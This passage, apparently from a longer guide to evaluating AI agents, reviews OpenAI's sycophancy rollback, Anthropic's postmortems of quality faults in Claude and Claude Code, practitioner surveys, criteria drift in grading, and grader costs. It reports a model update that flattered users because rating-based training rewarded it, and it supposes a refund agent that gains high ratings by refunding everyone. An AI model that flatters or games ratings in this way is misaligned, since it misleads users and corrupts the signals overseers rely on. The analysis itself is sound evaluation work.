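A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company knew before the release. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

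The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but none of the tests that decided releases measured it. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken another signal that had kept flattery in check. The user trial then judged the new model partly by the same kind of ratings. Users who enjoy flattery would reward it in both training and the trial, so the trial wasn't an independent oracle for this fault. The refund team would make the same mistake if it trained and tested its agent on customer ratings, because an agent that refunds everyone would score very well.

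OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use and user feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when trial results look good, and planned early trials with volunteers for some releases.

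OpenAI also decided to give its expert testers' impressions more weight. It doesn't say how often the testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they often do, their doubts are weak evidence of a problem, though they could still justify a few hours of reading conversations.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

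| Fault | What it did | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Made some of Sonnet 4's answers worse | 5 August | 4 to 16 September, later on Amazon's service |
| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New word-choosing code exposed a fault in a compiler | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

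In all three cases, user complaints alerted Anthropic to the problem. The first few, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only when complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

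Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer can still be right. A rough calculation shows how hard the first fault was to detect. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If it cut accuracy on those from 80% to 40%, the score on a 1,000-question test of the live service would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.3 points. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, and the score would have fallen by over six points, but only if someone had run the test at about that time. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

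The fault also tended to affect the same users repeatedly. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Most questions asked in a single test conversation would probably reach the same kind of server, so asking 1,000 questions would reveal little more about the routing than asking one.

The stray characters were the easiest fault to check for automatically, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a rule takes little work to write, but few people would think of it before seeing Thai in an English answer. The compiler fault was harder to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A team that replayed a customer's conversation only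 once could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating complaints without weakening those rules, and it developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software.

### Three changes to Claude Code

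Anthropic published a similar report in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, each with a different testing problem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make it faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade-off, but it had misjudged how much users would mind the worse results, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

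The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing things. Human and automatic code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.

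A test can expose this bug only if it includes a break of over an hour followed by several more messages. The refund agent could fail the same way if a customer asks to return the bottle, goes to lunch and then continues the conversation. A property-based test with a simulated clock could try thousands of such breaks without waiting, but only if somebody thinks to vary the time.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed the lines of Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The score fell for both models that Anthropic tested, which makes the drop less likely to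 be the kind of chance result expected when many evaluations are run.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions and to release risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the code containing the March bug, along with related code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. That is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many false alarms such reviews would raise.

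User complaints were important in all of these incidents, but they rarely reveal mistakes that please the user. For example, a customer who receives $540.40 for a $54.04 bottle may never mention it. Flattery is partly a mistake of this kind.

### What teams say they use

Surveys cover more teams than incident reports but record only what people say they do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They recruited respondents through events and an online course at Berkeley, an industry meetup and social media. Of 306 valid responses, 86 concerned agents in use or on trial, and only 31 of those included an answer to the question about evaluation methods.

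LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 1,340 responses to a public survey in November and December 2025. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents, so its customers may be overrepresented. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at smaller teams, using interviews with 19 people between February and May 2025. The researchers found them through professional networks, social media and conferences.

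| | Pan and colleagues | LangChain | van der Maden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge outputs | 74% | 60% | 15 of 19 (experts) |
| Model-based graders | 52% | 53% | 3 of 19 |
| Automatic checks | 42% (fixed rules) | Not reported | 13 of 19 (including graders) |

The survey's 31 answers give a 95% interval of about 57% to 86% for human review. The intervals for graders (35% to 68%) and rules (26% to 59%) overlap so much that the survey doesn't show which is more common. Only three interviewees used graders, which could be because the interviews took place earlier in 2025 than the survey, or because many interviewees worked in small organisations.

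In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of agents used human evaluation. They write that these agents depend primarily on it, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it most. It also counts agents whose actions people approve in daily use. A clerk who reviews every refund can prevent bad payments, but the team learns the agent's failure rate only if it records what the clerk rejects and checks some of what the clerk approves.

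About three quarters of the survey respondents who used graders also used human review, as did every interviewed team with a grader. Some teams had experts check the cases where the grader was unsure and a random sample of the rest, which can catch mistakes in cases where the grader's confidence was high. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results, and relied on user feedback, trials and monitoring.

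In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some way of observing what their agents do, but only 37% evaluated them in live use. Among respondents with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation at all.

Teams can't always use the results they collect. Seventeen of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed gathered user feedback, but several doubted the value of a simple thumbs-down, which doesn't show whether the instructions, the document search or the model caused the problem. For the refund agent, a thumbs-down might mean that the agent misread the policy, or that the customer disliked a policy the agent had read correctly.

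### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't know what they want from a model until they see its outputs, which is a problem for rules and rubrics written in advance. They called the resulting changes in people's criteria *criteria drift*. They asked nine experienced developers to write checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, turned them into code or instructions for a grader, and chose the versions that best matched the developer's own grades. Each developer had up to 40 minutes.

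Some of the developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two developers at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that contained mostly proper nouns.

The nine developers also meant different things by the same words. All wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" entirely and another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character and matched only the second developer's grades.

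The study was a short session with nine people, using an old model and, for most of them, a task the researchers had chosen. Shankar and colleagues didn't measure whether the revised criteria were better. The developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

The later paper *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) gives more examples of standards that develop during grading. Participants used a tool that derived criteria from the texts they wanted to score. They mostly agreed with the suggested criteria, but four added to them after reading individual cases. One, who was scoring medical cases, added the patient's age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

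People can also change their verdicts without changing their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was only 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the importance of each criterion stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that individual ratings are inconsistent than that standards move in one direction. Ratings of refunds might be more consistent, because research ideas are harder to judge.

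An incomplete rubric can hide faults that a grader has recorded. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested their company's food-ordering agent with simulated customers. The automatic pass/fail check accepted all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. For 125 of 220 later conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of an order, and the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The rubric's only other categories were the customer's intent and personalisation.

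The final check also didn't use the rubric. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule, so the zero is weak evidence about the model's ability to spot faults. Of the 30 recurring problems that human review had confirmed, half were in areas the rubric had no category for, such as keeping track of the cart or handling allergies. Adding categories would have helped only if the company had also connected them to the final check.

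Criteria drift is a smaller problem for exact invariants. Reading more conversations may suggest new rules, but it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether a refund may exceed the payment. A criterion such as "explains the refusal clearly" will probably change several times. A sensible approach is to read perhaps 50 conversations before writing the rubric, revise it while grading another 50, then stop changing it and measure the failure rate on fresh conversations. A team that revises the rubric on the conversations it uses for the final measurement may fit the standard to the agent's behaviour. In related work, *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the grader fixed and audits the rubric.

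Each revision can also make old human labels wrong. Suppose the team has 1,000 labelled conversations, 10 of which failed. If it relaxes a criterion, it needs to reread only those 10, which takes 20 minutes. If it makes a criterion stricter, any of the 990 that passed might now fail, and rereading them takes 33 hours. The team can reduce this work by recording a separate verdict for each criterion, so that a change to the rule on explanations doesn't require rechecking the refund amounts.

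### Human hours

No published study appears to have measured the human hours that two or more of these methods take on the same system. The closest evidence compares grading speed or the quality of results.

In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a grader based on GPT-4o judged summaries of 522 support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators, and matched an expert's labels better than they did on almost every measure. The speed comparison leaves out the time the expert spent labelling, though the team needed those labels to check the grader. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that paid workers took 129 seconds to mark the errors in each text and cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for the model o3-mini. These figures also leave out the work of writing and testing the instructions.

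*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an older study at Microsoft, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, teams there spent 77% of their effort on manual testing. That percentage doesn't show how many hours they spent or how long a different method would have taken.

The best comparison of results comes from Meta. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a grader and a person judge each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a second person reads the conversation, both verdicts and the grader's reasoning, and decides. The table shows how often each approach was right about whether the agent had completed the customer's task.

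| | Grader alone | Person alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Luo and Gao don't report hours, but we can estimate them roughly from the accuracies. If the grader and the first person made independent errors, they would disagree on about 40% of conversations, so the combined approach would take 1.4 human readings per conversation. At two minutes per reading, 1,000 conversations would take 47 hours, compared with 33 for one person working alone, and accuracy would be 7 to 14 percentage points higher. If the grader and the person shared some errors, they would disagree less often and the work would take less time. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the accuracy gains are uncertain too.

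The grader needed a lot of maintenance. It had been in use for over a year before anyone audited the whole system against independently reviewed labels. Its Youden's J was then −0.022, no better than guessing, for failures caused by the agent rather than by missing business information. Its separate parts had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been making up for its mistakes. J rose to 0.55 over repeated audits, while the company revised its guidelines, improved the grader and retrained reviewers. Luo and Gao can't separate the effects of these changes. The company also tested reviewers every two weeks, which led to more than 70 reassignments.

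This maintenance can matter more than grading speed. Suppose the refund team spends 40 hours writing a rubric, labelling conversations and correcting the grader. A person could read 1,200 conversations in that time, so the grader saves time only if the team needs verdicts on more than 1,200. If the team has to repeat half of the work after every monthly update, the grader must replace at least 600 readings a month to make up for the time spent on updates.
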